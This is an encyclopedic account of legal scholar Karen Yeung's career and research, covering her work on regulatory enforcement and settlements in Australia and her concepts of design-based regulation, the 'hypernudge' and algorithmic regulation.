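# Karen Yeung: career, research and advisory work in law, regulation and technology

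## Education, academic posts and honours

Karen Yeung is an Australian-trained legal scholar who works on regulation and technology. Since January 2018 she has been Interdisciplinary Professorial Fellow in Law, Ethics and Informatics at the University of Birmingham in England, a post in both the law school and the School of Computer Science. Before that she taught at Oxford for ten years and then held a chair at King's College London. Her first research was on how an Australian agency enforced competition law, the rules against cartels and similar restraints on trade. She later studied technology as a means of controlling behaviour, including what she calls the "hypernudge", the use of data analysis to steer people's choices in a personalised and constantly updated way. She has also advised public bodies on the governance of artificial intelligence.

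Her understanding of regulation joins the two halves of her post. Yeung and Ranchordás, in *An Introduction to Law and Regulation* (second edition, 2024), define it as an organised and intentional attempt to manage risk or someone else's behaviour by exercising authority in response to a collective problem. The definition goes back to the first edition, which Yeung published with Bronwen Morgan in 2007. It draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. On this view, regulation consists of setting a standard, gathering information on whether people keep to it (monitoring), and acting to correct departures from it (enforcement). A thermostat does all three for room temperature. A food agency does them for a dairy when it limits bacteria in milk, tests samples and orders the recall of a bad batch.

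Software can take over any or all of these parts. A video platform can write a ban on copyrighted music into its code, scan every upload and block offending clips before a person has looked at them. Yeung studies such arrangements under the name "algorithmic regulation", along with the rules that bind the people who build and use them. The University of Birmingham's *Professor Karen Yeung* describes her field as the governance "of, and through, new and emerging technologies". Both sides of the field require some knowledge of engineering. For example, deciding how many false alarms a police risk-scoring tool may produce settles a question of fairness. The person deciding may not notice this, and a lawyer will not notice it without knowing how the tool works.

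Yeung and Ranchordás kept the three-part definition in 2024 but changed their account of what law contributes. The 2007 edition had offered two images, law as a threat and law as an umpire. They changed this account partly because students made little use of the images. The more serious reason was that they kept meeting policymakers and scholars of regulation, some of them with legal training, who regarded law as merely one more instrument for reaching a policy goal. In the new edition, they stress that law also restrains regulators through constitutional principles that guard against the abuse of power. Yeung's research applies values such as transparency, accountability, fair procedure and proportionality to computer systems.

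### Melbourne and Oxford

Yeung was born in Melbourne and took a combined degree in commerce and law at the University of Melbourne. In the Rhodes Trust's *Karen Yeung*, based on an interview of 12 August 2025, she recalls that she had planned to study only commerce and added law at her mother's suggestion. By her third year she knew she wanted to study further. As an undergraduate she did some research for the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces national competition and consumer law. She then spent six months as an articled clerk, or trainee lawyer, at a large commercial firm, as she recounts in Rhodes Scholarships in Australia's *Australian Reflections* (2017). She was admitted as a barrister and solicitor of the Supreme Court of Victoria but practised only briefly.

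Yeung came to England in 1993 on a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford. She had missed out on her own state's scholarship but won an Australia-at-Large award, which is not tied to a state. She studied for the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), a postgraduate degree, at Magdalen College.

Yeung had not planned an academic career. She wanted to stay in Britain, but law firms there found it hard to recruit from outside the European Union and she had an Australian passport. In her final year of study she saw an advertisement for a tutorial fellowship in commercial law at St Anne's College, applied, and by her own account forgot about it until the college called her for interview. She became an Oxford don at 25. She was a University Lecturer and Fellow of St Anne's for ten years, starting in about 1996, judging by her move to London in September 2006. She told the Rhodes Trust that her first year was "pure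 hell" because nobody offered a new tutor any guidance.

She took up the fellowship without a doctorate and later earned one through research for the ACCC. Shortly before her first sabbatical, she went to a seminar at Hertford College where the ACCC's chair was speaking. The chair remembered her from her undergraduate work and invited her to do research for the commission during her leave. She wrote a policy report, then returned to Oxford and turned it into a thesis for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) with the help of two supervisors. She says this was when she recognised academic work as her vocation.

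Yeung traces the conceptual foundations of all her later research to that project, and describes them as principles that "direct and constrain the exercise of authority". She made this judgement some two decades later, and people tend to see more unity in a career in hindsight. Still, the textbook lends it some support. A definition of regulation that she and Morgan published in 2007, when she had hardly begun her work on technology, was still useful in 2024 for a book with a chapter on technological innovation and passages on control through software.

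### King's College London and TELOS

Yeung left Oxford because its flat structure offered few chances of promotion and because her long-time collaborator had moved to another institution, leaving no one in the faculty whose interests were close enough to hers to work with. In September 2006 she took up a Chair in Law at King's College London, where the law school was setting up a centre to study technology. She told the Rhodes Trust that the move prompted her to redirect her research towards emerging technologies, the subject for which she is now known.

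The centre is TELOS, the Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society, though some descriptions omit "Ethics". King's College London dates it to 2007 and credits the initiative to Roger Brownsword, its founding director. The University of Birmingham says Yeung took her chair at King's to help establish it. The two accounts are compatible, since she arrived while King's was still preparing the centre. Yeung became director in 2012. Birmingham says she gave up the role at the end of 2017, while King's says she held it "until 2018". The difference may be only a few days, since her Birmingham post began in January 2018.

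King's asked the centre's researchers to examine the legal, ethical and social implications of new technologies in a way that would be useful to policymakers. The technologies ranged from digital surveillance and robots to genetics, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, and the areas of law from tort (the law of civil wrongs) to human rights and environmental law. This breadth rested on the assumption that such different inventions raise many of the same problems for law. If they do, a scholar who has studied consent in genetics, for instance, can contribute to work on consent to data collection, and researchers who work across the usual divisions of a law school will notice things that specialists miss. TELOS also aimed to build a network of experts, and to provide a forum for public debate and a point of contact for journalists.

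Both King's and Birmingham credit their own people with helping to create "law and technology" as a field. Universities often make such claims, but *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*, which Yeung edited with Brownsword and Eloise Scotford in 2017, is some outside evidence for this one. Academic presses rarely commission handbooks on subjects they don't recognise as fields.

Yeung became a Distinguished Visiting Fellow at Melbourne Law School in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Karen Yeung*, a biography from about 2018. In her textbook she gives her titles there as Melbourne Senior Fellow and Honorary Professor, and recalls regular visits to teach an intensive master's course on regulatory policy and practice. Most of her students were professionals working in regulation. The visits ended when the Covid pandemic stopped international travel.

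### The Birmingham chair

The World Economic Forum describes Yeung as the University of Birmingham's "first Interdisciplinary Chair". The university's call for candidates for this type of chair invited established professors to propose its field and intellectual focus, which are normally set in advance. The research had to be interdisciplinary, and the holder would belong to two or more schools. Yeung therefore presumably proposed the combination of law, ethics and informatics (the study of computing and information) in her title.

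The call also described the duties the professor might have, which included leading research across the schools, bringing in grants, teaching at least one undergraduate course and, where possible, developing a postgraduate programme. The duties also included advising government and national and international bodies, so Yeung's committee work, already considerable by 2018, falls within the job as Birmingham described it.

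The main result for teaching was a new interdisciplinary degree, which Birmingham launched in September 2021 for people with a legal background who wanted to learn some data science and understand the difficulties of regulating new technologies. The Office for Students, the regulator of higher education in England, gave Yeung an award to develop teaching materials for the degree. The award also paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Riccardo Piselli, who gathered and analysed texts for the second edition of the textbook. Students on the university's MSc in Responsible Data Science commented on early drafts of the chapters.

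Three research projects stand out in the University of Birmingham's *Algorithmic accountability*, an account of her research group from about 2019 or 2020:

- The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, paid for a study of blockchain in healthcare. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in common, so that no single party can quietly alter it. The project looked at the legal, ethical, technical and governance problems of using one for medical purposes, and asked what real value the technology could offer.
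- The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, supported FATAL4JUSTICE?, an investigation of algorithmic decision-making in criminal justice.
- The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, backed work with the BBC on the personalisation of media content, at a time when the broadcaster was considering how to use AI and data-driven services.

The Wellcome project lasted one year and the Volkswagen award four, according to *Karen Yeung*, a biography from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre for research on automated decision-making. Yeung was a principal investigator on the Volkswagen project and had four German collaborators, one each from computer science, neuropsychology, law and political science. The Birmingham chair was meant to encourage this mix of disciplines, and the criminal justice project led her to work more closely with computer scientists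 than her earlier posts had required. Adam Harkens, the project's research associate at Birmingham, later wrote with her about the design of such tools. Emma Rengers, a doctoral researcher in the group, worked on the governance of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

Four more grants followed these projects. The University of Birmingham lists one as EU funding, from June 2019 to December 2023, and two from British research councils, which ran from February 2023 to January 2025 and from December 2023 to May 2025. The fourth, from September 2022 to August 2025, came through a British government scheme that guaranteed money for researchers who had won awards under the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

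### Honours and fellowships

Yeung's 1993 Rhodes Scholarship is her earliest distinction and the one she gives the most weight. Oxford did not open the scholarships to women until 1977. She was formerly a visiting fellow at Melbourne and has also spent research leave at Harvard.

ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists her as a Scholar. This recognition is more unusual because its members mostly specialise in machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The ELLIS page *Karen Yeung* gives her areas as ethics, law, human-AI interaction, and technology's relation to media and democracy.

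Around 2020, Yeung sat on the editorial boards of two long-standing British law journals, the *Modern Law Review* and *Public Law*. She was also on the boards of *Big Data & Society* and *Technology and Regulation*, which publish work by both lawyers and social scientists.

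## Early work on how regulators enforce the law

Regulators usually talk to firms they suspect of breaking the law. Most cases end in a warning, a promise or an agreed penalty, and few go to trial. In *Securing Compliance* (2004), Yeung asked when such bargains are legitimate. Other researchers had already described how regulators behave, but she examined the principles that limit what they may do, using Australian competition law as her main example. In 2001, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had published her study of the same area of law, *The Public Enforcement of Australian Competition Law*.

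### Bargaining and constitutional values

Settling a case saves the regulator time and money and spares the firm a trial. But a trial protects people by making the regulator prove its case in public to an impartial judge, and other firms can learn from the judgment what the law requires. A private settlement lacks these protections, and neither party has much reason to object. Courts rarely get a chance to intervene later, because firms seldom challenge terms they have agreed to.

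Yeung proposed testing enforcement methods against constitutional values, the principles that limit public power. Even a cheap and effective method can fail this test. The values that matter most for settlements are fair procedure, transparency, accountability, participation by the people affected, and substantive fairness, which concerns the outcome, including whether it is proportionate to the breach.

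She began with penalties, since the threat of a penalty gives the regulator much of its bargaining power. The two main views are that a penalty should match the seriousness of the wrong and that it should make the offence unprofitable. Under the second view, the size of the penalty depends on the chance of detection. If a cartel gains $2 million and has a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $8 million to make the average cartel unprofitable. A firm that is caught then pays more than four times what it gained, partly because others escaped detection.

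Yeung drew on both schools of thought. An Australian court had already moved away from the first in *TPC v CSR*, a 1990 case that later courts still cite. Justice French described competition penalties as regulatory rather than penal, and saw no need to measure a firm's conduct against general morality, according to Australian Competition Law's *Penalties and remedies*. Parliament later raised the maximum penalty to the greater of $10 million or three times the gain, with effect from 2007. For large cartels, a cap of three times the gain deters only if the chance of detection is better than one in three. Melbourne Law School's *Civil penalties for cartel conduct* reports that a 2018 OECD review found the penalties too low to deter.

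Only a court can impose these penalties, but the ACCC and the firm may agree on a figure and ask the judge to order it. The judge then hears no opposing argument and sees only the facts both sides have agreed on. Judges cannot always accept agreed figures without handing the decision to the regulator, but rejecting them often would remove the reason to negotiate. The same difficulty arose in a 2013 Canadian disciplinary case, which the public lawyer Paul Daly discusses in *Administration and Discretion*. The judge held that such negotiations work only if both sides can be fairly confident that their agreement will stand.

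With an enforceable undertaking, the regulator accepts a written promise from a firm without first going to court, but can go to court if the firm breaks it. *Enforceable Undertaking* (Nehme, 2010) explains that Australia's competition regulator often settled cases informally before the 1990s, but it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce the settlements. Parliament responded in 1992 by adding section 87B to the Trade Practices Act 1974. The section remains in the Act, which is now called the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*. It lets the regulator accept an undertaking "in connection with a matter" on which it has a power or function, so an undertaking can contain a very wide range of terms. The firm can withdraw or change its promise only with the regulator's consent. If the firm breaks the promise, a court can order it to comply, give up its gains or compensate the people it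 has harmed.

A hypothetical case shows how Yeung's framework applies. Suppose the ACCC suspects that a wholesaler of garden tools has illegally ordered shops not to discount its products. The wholesaler denies it. Its lawyers estimate a 30% chance of losing at trial, a likely penalty of $1 million and unrecoverable legal costs of $600,000, so a trial would cost it $900,000 on average. The ACCC offers to drop the case if the wholesaler stops the alleged conduct, trains its sales staff, pays for yearly audits and gives $200,000 to a consumer education fund. The wholesaler accepts these terms, which would cost it $400,000 in total.

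The wholesaler's consent is weak evidence of guilt, because the trial alone would have cost $600,000 and it would have signed even if it had been certain to win. Fair procedure therefore depends on how the ACCC negotiated, and above all on whether it disclosed its evidence and listened to the reply before naming its terms. The shoppers who may have overpaid took no part in the talks and will receive none of the $200,000, which is a failure of participation. The ACCC publishes the undertaking but not the offers that either side refused, so transparency is partial. As for accountability, no judge has decided whether the wholesaler broke the law. Substantive fairness depends on whether the payment is proportionate to the breach, and whether a rival in the same position would have got the same terms.

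The settlement may still be justified. The ACCC could correct many of these faults by disclosing its evidence, consulting the shops and publishing its reasons. But each step takes time, and the ACCC settled partly to save time.

Reviewers welcomed the book for raising the question. Aileen McHarg, in the *Modern Law Review*, called it "novel and thought-provoking" and wondered how many other scholars of compliance would take up Yeung's challenge to give legitimacy the attention it deserves. Fiona Haines, in the *Australian and New Zealand Journal of Criminology*, thought it essential for anyone considering serious research in the area. The publisher selected both extracts for publicity, so they are unlikely to show any reservations the reviewers had.

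### The dispute over undertakings

*Too Soft or Too Severe?* (Hardy and Howe, 2013) describes two criticisms of enforceable undertakings. Some critics think they are too lenient because they give offenders another chance when punishment would do more good. Yeung objected that they can be unfair to the accused firm because the regulator has wide discretion with little oversight by the courts. If the process is poor, she wrote, undertakings "may tend to thwart, rather than nurture" constitutional values.

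Christine Parker, an Australian scholar of business regulation, defended undertakings in a 2004 article as a form of restorative justice, in which the people with a stake in an offence work out together how to repair the harm and prevent further offences. Undertakings suit this aim because a regulator can negotiate promises that no court would order, and because senior managers usually do the negotiating and so have to commit themselves to the changes. Parker thought that critics such as Yeung overestimated how far regulators could abuse their discretion. She wanted courts to intervene mainly in cases of serious breaches of fair procedure, and otherwise favoured looser accountability through publicity, consultation and non-binding review.

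The disagreement is therefore about whether publicity and consultation can replace a judge. Hardy and Howe's study of the Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces minimum pay and conditions in Australia, is a useful test. They read all 26 or so undertakings that the agency and its predecessor had accepted by June 2012, and interviewed about 60 of its inspectors, managers and lawyers. The agency did much of what Parker wanted. It published its policy and every undertaking it accepted, and insisted that firms admit the breach.

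Yet Hardy and Howe found no clear pattern in which cases the agency settled this way, except that it seemed to prefer larger businesses. Of the 15 undertakings it accepted in its first two years with the power, 13 were with businesses of at least 25 employees. The agency also did not disclose how many proposed undertakings had fallen through. Outsiders could read each agreed undertaking but could not tell whether the agency treated similar firms alike, which supports Yeung's objection. However, the numbers are small, and the agency had reasons to concentrate on large employers, whose breaches affect more workers.

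Marina Nehme, who wrote her doctoral thesis on undertakings given to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, has evidence for both sides. She describes an undertaking in which the construction company Multiplex, which ASIC suspected of failing to keep the market informed, agreed to pay investors $32 million. Shareholders in the telecoms company Telstra brought a class action over a similar complaint and settled after almost two years for $5 million, of which $1.25 million went to their lawyers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cases may have differed greatly in strength and in the losses involved. Nehme also points out that the law does not oblige ASIC to consider victims, so whether an undertaking repairs any harm depends on the regulator's policy.

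In another 2010 article, Nehme asked whether undertakings are procedurally fair. Hardy and Howe report her as arguing that a firm is less likely to change its culture, one of the main aims of an undertaking, if it resents how the regulator treated it. If she is right, fair procedure makes undertakings more effective as well as more legitimate, which brings Yeung's concern closer to Parker's.

Later work has not resolved the objection. The Australian Law Reform Commission had called in 2003 for legislation to specify what undertakings may contain. In *Statutory undertakings*, a judge's survey of the subject, Robertson (2015) found that few cases under section 87B and similar laws had reached the courts. In a comparison of 18 Australian regulators, Nehme reported heavy criticism of undertakings as opaque and insufficiently accountable. Parker also came to favour a larger role for the courts.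 In *Negotiating Enforcement and Sanctioning in Regulatory Capitalism*, Parker (2009) still defended collaborative settlement but argued for "problem-solving courts", which suggests that she no longer thought publicity and consultation were enough.

### "Better regulation" in Britain

Yeung applied the argument to the United Kingdom in a 2013 article. She criticised the "better regulation" movement, which wanted regulators to intervene less and rely more on advice and agreement. The government was then implementing the Hampton Report, a 2005 review for the Treasury that had recommended this approach. Yeung examined three practices, from the hardest to the softest: negotiated penalties, undertakings and advice to individual firms on how to comply.

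Even advice can cause problems, because an inspector who privately tells one firm what will satisfy a rule in practice decides what the rule means for that firm, and competitors cannot see or challenge the advice.

Yeung granted that negotiation is often quicker, cheaper and less hostile than going to court, and that it allows creative solutions. She attributed the conflict to differences in how bargaining and adjudication settle disputes. Each side in a bargain gives up something to get something else, and the result stands because both accept it, whereas in court a neutral judge applies the law and gives reasons. The features that make bargaining flexible also move it away from open, reasoned decision-making, so a regulator can't have all the benefits of both. She accused the movement of a "largely one-dimensional, instrumental" view of law, a phrase Daly quotes.

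Daly discussed her article alongside the work of two American scholars, David Barron and Todd Rakoff, who welcomed laws that let agencies waive some of their provisions. They too wanted agencies to give reasons for each waiver. Supporters and critics of flexible enforcement can agree on that requirement, although it does not guarantee oversight by a court. The problem also persists in competition law, where Brook (2023), in *Do EU and U.K. Antitrust "Bite"?*, found that European and British authorities did not live up to their rhetoric of hard enforcement.

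### "Trial by media": the study of press releases

Publicity can punish a firm before a court hears the case. In the early 2000s, Australian businesses accused the ACCC and its chair, Allan Fels, of "trial by media". The Business Council of Australia complained that the agency had issued as many as six press releases on a matter before starting proceedings. After a raid on the oil company Caltex, a photograph showed ACCC staff carrying out boxes that allegedly contained no documents from the premises. Fels replied that business had devised the accusation to keep the agency quiet.

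Healey (2003) recounts in *The ACCC and the Media* that a judge had voiced similar concerns in 2001. The ACCC and the Electricity Supply Association of Australia disagreed about whether certain consumer protections applied to electricity contracts, and Fels called the association's legal advice "absurd" on national television. Justice Finn dismissed the association's case but said the ACCC's stance might be "good public theatre" without being good public administration.

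In a paper for a conference in Melbourne in September 2002, Yeung first applied her framework to publicity as a means of enforcement. She concluded that publicity was usually lawful but could be ethically questionable. Existing research suggested that it hurt the firms concerned, but was less clear on whether it improved compliance. She thought the danger to fair procedure was greatest before judgment, when a press release could persuade the public that a firm was guilty, and that accurate publicity after a trial did not pose this problem.

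She then reviewed the ACCC's media releases from 2001, looking at the stage that each case had reached and at how the agency presented it. Healey gives the results as percentages, without the number of releases behind them:

| What Yeung examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Releases about investigations | 1.5% of all releases |
| Releases about pending proceedings | 10% of all releases |
| Litigation releases that mentioned the defendant's views | 25% |
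| Cases in which the ACCC presented itself as the winner | 95% |

The first two figures are evidence against the charge of trial by media. Few releases appeared at the stages when publicity does the most harm, and those that announced new proceedings were cautious and generally free of comment. Most releases about final judgments also explained what the decision meant for other firms, which helps clarify the law.

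The other two figures concern balance. Even releases that mentioned the defendant's views often gave little more than an admission of unlawful conduct, and very few releases before trial warned that the allegations were unproven. Yeung regarded the neglect of defendants' views as clear evidence of "spin control". The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because a regulator that sues only when its evidence is strong will win most of its cases. A high figure is therefore evidence of spin only if the agency claimed more than the courts had given it. The electricity case is a partial example, because the ACCC counted it as a win and left the judge's criticism out of its release, though the release acknowledged that he had not settled the legal question.

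Yeung concluded that the claims of trial by media "may have been overstated", but that there was "clearly room for improvement". Publicity might have made the ACCC look vigorous but less even-handed. She called the study a "partial evaluation" because it covered only press releases and did not measure whether publicity reduced breaches of the law. The restriction to press releases matters a good deal, because an agency controls them more carefully than any other form of publicity, and two of the best-known complaints concerned a television interview and a photograph.

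The paper soon reached a government inquiry into competition law led by Sir Daryl Dawson, a former High Court judge, and two colleagues. The Dawson Review received 212 public submissions, according to Australian Competition Law's *Dawson Report 2003*, and many complained about the ACCC's use of the media. Yeung's study gave the inquiry more systematic evidence. When she published it as *Does the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission Engage in "Trial by Media"?* (2005), she described the inquiry's recommendations on the media as based on the study's findings. The submissions had raised similar concerns, so it is hard to say how much the study itself influenced the recommendations.

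The review recommended a code of conduct for formal and informal comment. Under the code, the ACCC would decline to discuss investigations, except to confirm or deny in exceptional circumstances that one existed. It would announce new proceedings only in a formal, factual release, and report outcomes in an accurate and balanced way. The last point went further than the policy ASIC had followed since 1993, which dealt mainly with when to comment. Healey thought the complaints against the ACCC were mainly about content and balance, and Yeung's results support her view. The government accepted the recommendations in April 2003. The ACCC replied that the proposed code was already essentially its normal policy, and Fels called it "fairly mild".

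No code followed for 13 years. In the meantime the ACCC seems to have become less careful in how it announced new cases, a practice Yeung had found careful. *Trial by Media* (2014), a post on a blog about Australian competition and consumer law, complained that for about 18 months the agency had been adding commentary to these announcements, where it had once given only the bare facts. Another government inquiry, the Harper Review, then told the ACCC to adopt a code based on Dawson's principles, and the agency published one in November 2016. Its chair, Rod Sims, said in the announcement that the code balanced fairness to those under investigation with openness to the public.

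The new code was looser than the one Dawson had proposed. *Roll up, roll up!* (2016), a summary by the law firm Mallesons, explains that the ACCC may comment on an investigation when it judges this to be in the public interest. A release on new proceedings sets out the allegations, the remedy the agency seeks and its reasons for acting. All three come from the ACCC's side, so a release could follow these rules and still be one-sided in the way Yeung found in 2001. Mallesons thought the code mostly described the agency's existing practice.

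### The textbook

In the 2007 edition of *An Introduction to Law and Regulation*, Yeung and Morgan combine extracts from other scholars with commentary of their own. The book starts with theories of regulation, then covers its techniques, enforcement, accountability and international forms. Feaver (2007), in *Book Review*, praised it as one of the few books to explain the "nuts and bolts" of regulation, which political scientists tended to overlook. He thought some extracts were poorly chosen and wanted more on public choice theory, which uses economics to explain why governments regulate and whose interests they serve.

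Feaver's most interesting criticism was that the chapter on enforcement left out judicial review, the power of courts to check whether public bodies have acted lawfully. The book discussed it later, under accountability, but he thought the authors had underplayed the influence of public law on how regulators behave. The gap is surprising because Yeung had also written *Securing Compliance*, although she had argued there that much enforcement takes place without the courts.

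The second edition, which Yeung and Ranchordás published in November 2024, gives more weight to law as a restraint on regulators. Yeung had made the same point a decade earlier in criticising the "better regulation" movement.

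## Research on technology as a means of regulation

After moving to King's College London in 2006, Yeung began to study forms of regulation that need no official to enforce them, such as locked doors. An early result was a chapter on regulation by design in *Regulating Technologies* (2008), a collection she edited with Roger Brownsword. This kind of regulation prevents the private bargaining between officials and firms that had worried her in the Australian cases, but it also removes the person who could listen to an excuse, give reasons or let a small breach pass.

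### Design-based regulation

Yeung's research examines design-based regulation, which means steering behaviour by building limits or prompts into products, places or systems. One of her examples is the ignition lock in some cars that prevents the engine from starting until the people inside have fastened their seat belts. Parliament could instead require seat belts by law and leave the police to fine drivers who ignore the rule. Yeung distinguishes design-based regulation from using technology merely to help with monitoring or enforcement, as a security camera or a car alarm does.

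*Design-based regulation and patient safety* (Yeung and Dixon-Woods, 2010) applies the idea to medicine. Yeung later mentioned the case of Wayne Jowett, a British teenager who died in 2001 after a doctor in Nottingham injected the cancer drug vincristine into his spine instead of a vein. A syringe that did not fit a spinal needle would have prevented the injection, however tired or badly trained the doctor was. Yeung and Dixon-Woods describe such constraints as "self-executing", but point out that a design may also contain its makers' values, which its users may never notice.

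Yeung worries mainly about responsibility. A driver who cannot start the car without a seat belt deserves no credit for wearing one and gets no practice in deciding to. This hardly matters for seat belts, but in 2011 Yeung compared the conditions for moral choice to a common pasture, which many farmers can ruin together even if none of them does much harm alone. If a society designed out every kind of wrongdoing, its members might have few chances to choose to act well. The comparison explains why harmless cases can add up, but a regulator cannot use it to tell when there are too many.

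Regulating through technology can also weaken political responsibility. When the British government pressed internet companies in 2013 to filter "adult" material by default, the campaign group Open Rights Group objected that no legislation authorised the filters. People whose websites were wrongly blocked therefore had no obvious way to complain. Legal philosophers have not settled the broader question of human agency. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) suggests that familiar legal systems are moving from control by law towards control by technology, and asks whether agency can survive the change.

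### The hypernudge

Most design constrains people less than an ignition lock does. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any feature of a choice setting that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. If a cafeteria puts fruit in front of chocolate cake, more customers will take fruit, although they can still reach the cake. Nudges work because people often choose by habit and mental shortcut.

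Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argued that search rankings, product recommendations and social media feeds influence users' choices. Few people look beyond the first page or two of search results, so the company that ranks the results has a large influence on what they read. The user still makes the decision, unlike in fully automated systems such as software that approves or refuses a loan.

To show what personal data and constant updating add, Yeung compared a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either of them. But a hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. Google Maps suggests a route for each driver, and changes it when the driver misses a turn or traffic builds up ahead. Such a system uses data in three ways:

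- It adjusts the choices it offers in response to what the user does and to changes in the surroundings.
- It sends data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes.
- It adjusts the choices again in response to trends among all its users.

The system therefore sets standards, monitors behaviour and changes it continuously, in a single loop. Yeung called this a hypernudge. It also reaches far more people than a speed hump, which affects one or two vehicles at a time. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users to see whether the emotions in other people's posts affected what the users wrote.

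Facebook said that these users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Data protection law relies heavily on this kind of notice and consent, which Yeung considered inadequate for several reasons. Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and one study she cites estimated that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year. Short notices leave out important details, while complete ones overwhelm the reader. People also deal with hundreds of companies, and the harm may come from many small disclosures combined. Companies also gather data hoping to find uses for it later. Facebook had probably not thought of the experiment when its users signed up, so it could not have told them about it in its terms.

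In Yeung's view, even valid consent to the use of data is not consent to deception. She imagined a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthy food is at the front to encourage people to choose it. The sign would remove the deception but would probably weaken the nudge. She also imagined Facebook posting a notice that its feed favours the political candidates it prefers. Users who read the notice and stayed might have consented to the practice, but most would never read it.

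Her last objection would apply even if everyone read the notices. Liberal political theory offers few grounds for objecting to a feed designed to keep people scrolling if they have knowingly agreed to it. Yeung drew on studies of technology and surveillance to argue that the tools people use every day shape what they want and how they see the world. She compared the consent of some users to that of a compulsive gambler, and called for enforceable limits on hypernudges and for public participation in their design.

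The article is more convincing on the weakness of consent than on the strength of hypernudges. Yeung called them "extraordinarily powerful" but set aside researchers' doubts about whether nudges work. A later study by Festic, reported in Ulbricht and Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2021), provides some evidence against this claim. It found that internet users do not follow automated recommendations blindly, although only a few were aware of the risks.

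Other writers took up the concept and questioned it. *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared Yeung's concept with the commentator's own work on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. The commentator had already concluded that such systems threaten human agency, and welcomed Yeung's use of behavioural economics as another way to understand the threat.

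Mills, an economist at the University of Leeds, was more critical in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022). He argued that neither Yeung nor the scholars who followed her had explained how a hypernudge differs from an ordinary nudge, and that personalisation alone was not enough to distinguish them. In one American study, researchers texted school students reminders to apply for financial aid, varying the message according to how far each student had got with the form. Mills did not count this as a hypernudge, since it took only a short computer script. He thought hypernudges differ from ordinary nudges in how quickly the system responds and how many sources of data it draws on.

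Mills defined a hypernudge as a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback. By this definition, one suggestion from Google Maps is a nudge and the whole service is a hypernudge. He also doubted that a speed hump is a nudge, because a nudge must be cheap to avoid and driving fast over a hump can damage the car.

Yeung's article already contains part of an answer, since it describes hypernudges as self-contained systems with continuous feedback. Mills's definition makes this feature essential, so it corrects her examples more than her argument. The correction still matters in practice, because a regulator who looked for hypernudges one message at a time would miss the continuous feedback that distinguishes them.

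### Eight types of algorithmic regulation

Yeung's article *Algorithmic regulation*, published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, covers both hypernudges, which leave the final choice to the user, and systems that act by themselves. She defines algorithmic regulation as the use of decision-making systems that continually collect data from the activity they regulate and use it to manage risk or change behaviour, in pursuit of a goal set in advance. Each of the three parts of regulation can take two forms, which gives eight types.

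Rental scooters make a convenient example. Suppose a city wants to stop riders from injuring pedestrians:

| Part of regulation | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixed: the limit is always 20 km/h | Adaptive: software changes the limit as pavements fill up |
| Monitoring | Past behaviour: the scooter records its actual speed | Prediction: software infers from earlier trips that a rider is likely to speed |
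| Enforcement | Recommendation: software alerts a warden, who decides what to do | Automatic: software cuts the motor's power |

A fixed limit, recorded speeds and a warden together are close to ordinary law enforcement. If the limit adapts, speeding is predicted and enforcement is automatic, the software may slow down a rider who has not broken any rule, under a limit the rider could not have looked up beforehand, and without any human decision. Adaptive standards make the rules harder to know, predictions burden people for things they have not done, and automatic enforcement leaves nobody to hear an excuse. The classification helps a regulator separate these problems. For example, the city could keep the changing limit, which might prevent accidents outside a school, and still leave penalties to the warden.

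The subject soon attracted scholars from several disciplines. Lodge and Yeung published papers from a workshop on algorithmic regulation that the King's law school had helped to fund in support of TELOS, its technology centre. In 2019 they edited a book on the subject.

Ulbricht and Yeung reconsidered the concept in 2021, in their introduction to a special issue of *Regulation & Governance* about it. Some contributors had found systems that did not fit it. Bellanova and de Goede, for example, studied security programmes that use airline and banking data to flag people for closer inspection. A flag is formally advice to an official, but a traveller whom the official then questions may experience it as a punishment, so it falls somewhere between a recommendation and an automatic penalty. The goals of such programmes can also be vague and change over time, whereas Yeung's definition assumes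 a goal set in advance.

Two United Nations platforms that map haze and cyclones fall outside the definition because they neither make nor recommend decisions. Yet their designers choose what users will see, and those choices can affect what people do. Ulbricht and Yeung accepted that the 2017 article had not explained what counts as a decision and had largely taken the supply of data for granted.

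Ulbricht and Yeung nevertheless defended the concept as a "skeleton" to which other researchers could add detail. Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, for example, had developed its three parts into a framework for studying Uber, and found that the company's app left drivers almost no room to disobey, although Uber described them as independent. Ulbricht and Yeung also widened the concept to include the regulation of algorithms as well as regulation by them. Their defence is reasonable for a concept meant to help researchers from different fields compare cases. It is less convincing for the eightfold classification, because flagging shows that the line between recommending and enforcing is not always clear. Neither was a neutral judge, since Yeung had invented the concept and Ulbricht had helped to develop it.

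### Design choices in criminal justice tools

At Birmingham, Yeung turned to systems that public authorities were already using. In a two-part article in *Public Law* in 2023, she and Adam Harkens asked how apparently technical choices in the design of criminal justice tools create constitutional dangers. They examined three tools that estimate the risk a person poses and argued that developers routinely overlook principles of public law. They recommended that developers work closely with public lawyers throughout a tool's development.

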